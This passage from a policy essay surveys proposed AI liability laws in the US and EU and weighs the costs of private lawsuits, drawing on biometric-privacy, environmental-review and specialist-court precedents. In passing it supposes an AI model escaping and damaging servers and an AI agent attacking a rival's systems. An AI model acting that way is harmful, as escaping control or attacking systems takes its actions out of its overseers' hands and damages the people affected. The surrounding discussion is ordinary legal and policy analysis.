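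The most drastic bill relies on government enforcement. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency, prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", but do not mention private suits. Trahan's other main proposal, a draft Great American AI Act, would require published risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties and injunctions for companies that don't comply (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could close some of the state routes to court that are now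 the most open.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would declare the training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. They could not defend themselves by saying that the model acted autonomously. Catastrophic harm means at least one of the following:

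- 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage in a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Only people who had suffered such harm could sue privately. The bill's findings state that no victim could absorb or insure against a disaster on this scale, which is a good reason to let somebody act before one happens. The attorney general could seek an injunction, but it is unclear what grounds there would be before a disaster, because the bill makes developers liable for harm without prohibiting dangerous training. An escape that damaged a few servers would probably not qualify, so the bill would not cover most of the near misses that matter to Weil.

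Few of these proposals have advanced far. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats are preparing bills on testing and company liability for the new Congress in January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

Europe has also mostly chosen compensation. New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product, but a claimant must still have suffered damage. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

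### The costs of letting more people sue

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper against private enforcement, Goldberg and Hansen argue that lawyers who profit from penalties sue over trivial breaches that hurt nobody. Both are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies. Their best example is an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people could sue without any harm beyond the breach itself. Illinois had 9 such cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the next. The restaurant chain White Castle faced a potential bill of $17 billion because its employees scanned their fingerprints at work.

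This is good evidence that a payment for every violation attracts lawsuits, but weaker evidence against a right to seek only an injunction. Goldberg and Hansen also report that claimants received an average of $506 while lawyers got $11.5 million, though that seems to compare one person's payment with the fees for a whole case. Illinois has since limited each person to one payment, no matter how many times a company scanned them.

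Goldberg and Hansen would leave enforcement to officials, who can let a well-meaning company fix its mistake. California's attorney general said that 75 percent of businesses that got a notice under the state's privacy law then complied. Pollution law gives companies a similar chance by requiring citizens to give 60 days' notice before they sue. Goldberg and Hansen's claim that state AI bills with private suits have failed is out of date. In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which lets people sue over violations of its rules on companion chatbots, but only if they have been injured.

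Delay is a more serious objection. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, studied 387 appeals over federal environmental reviews from 2013 to 2022. The appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the reviews were published, and the government won about 80 percent of them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the 3,600-page environmental study for a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies.

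But those 387 cases were the disputes that went furthest. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that only about 1 in 450 federal environmental decisions led to a lawsuit. That may understate the burden, since officials also write very long studies to avoid being sued. A law on AI could limit delay by requiring a judge's permission before a case proceeds. English judicial review requires this, and claimants usually have at most three months to start a case.

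Businesses can also misuse a right to sue in the public interest to hinder competitors. In 2000 a California appeals court stopped Waste Management from using the state's environmental review law against a rival landfill, because the company's real interest was commercial. In 2011 the California Supreme Court rejected that strict approach and let a coalition of plastic bag makers and distributors challenge a city's ban on plastic bags. The coalition argued that the ban might harm the environment by increasing the use of paper bags, but it lost. An AI company could similarly cite safety concerns to challenge a competitor's next model for commercial reasons.

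Accrediting the organisations that can sue is the obvious way to keep AI developers from using lawsuits against their rivals. The EU's directive on representative actions already requires organisations that sue across borders to be independent of businesses with a stake in the case. An AI statute could also bar developers from suing their rivals, except when a rival's AI agent has attacked their own systems.

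Judges' lack of expertise is harder to fix, as the D.C. Circuit's long argument about tyre statistics showed. One option is a specialist court, such as the Land and Environment Court in the Australian state of New South Wales. Any person can ask it to stop a breach of planning law, and it has commissioners with technical training as well as judges. Critics predicted a wave of harassing lawsuits when it opened in 1980, but a later chief judge, Jerrold Cripps, said this had not happened. An AI court would have more trouble finding commissioners, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies it would judge.
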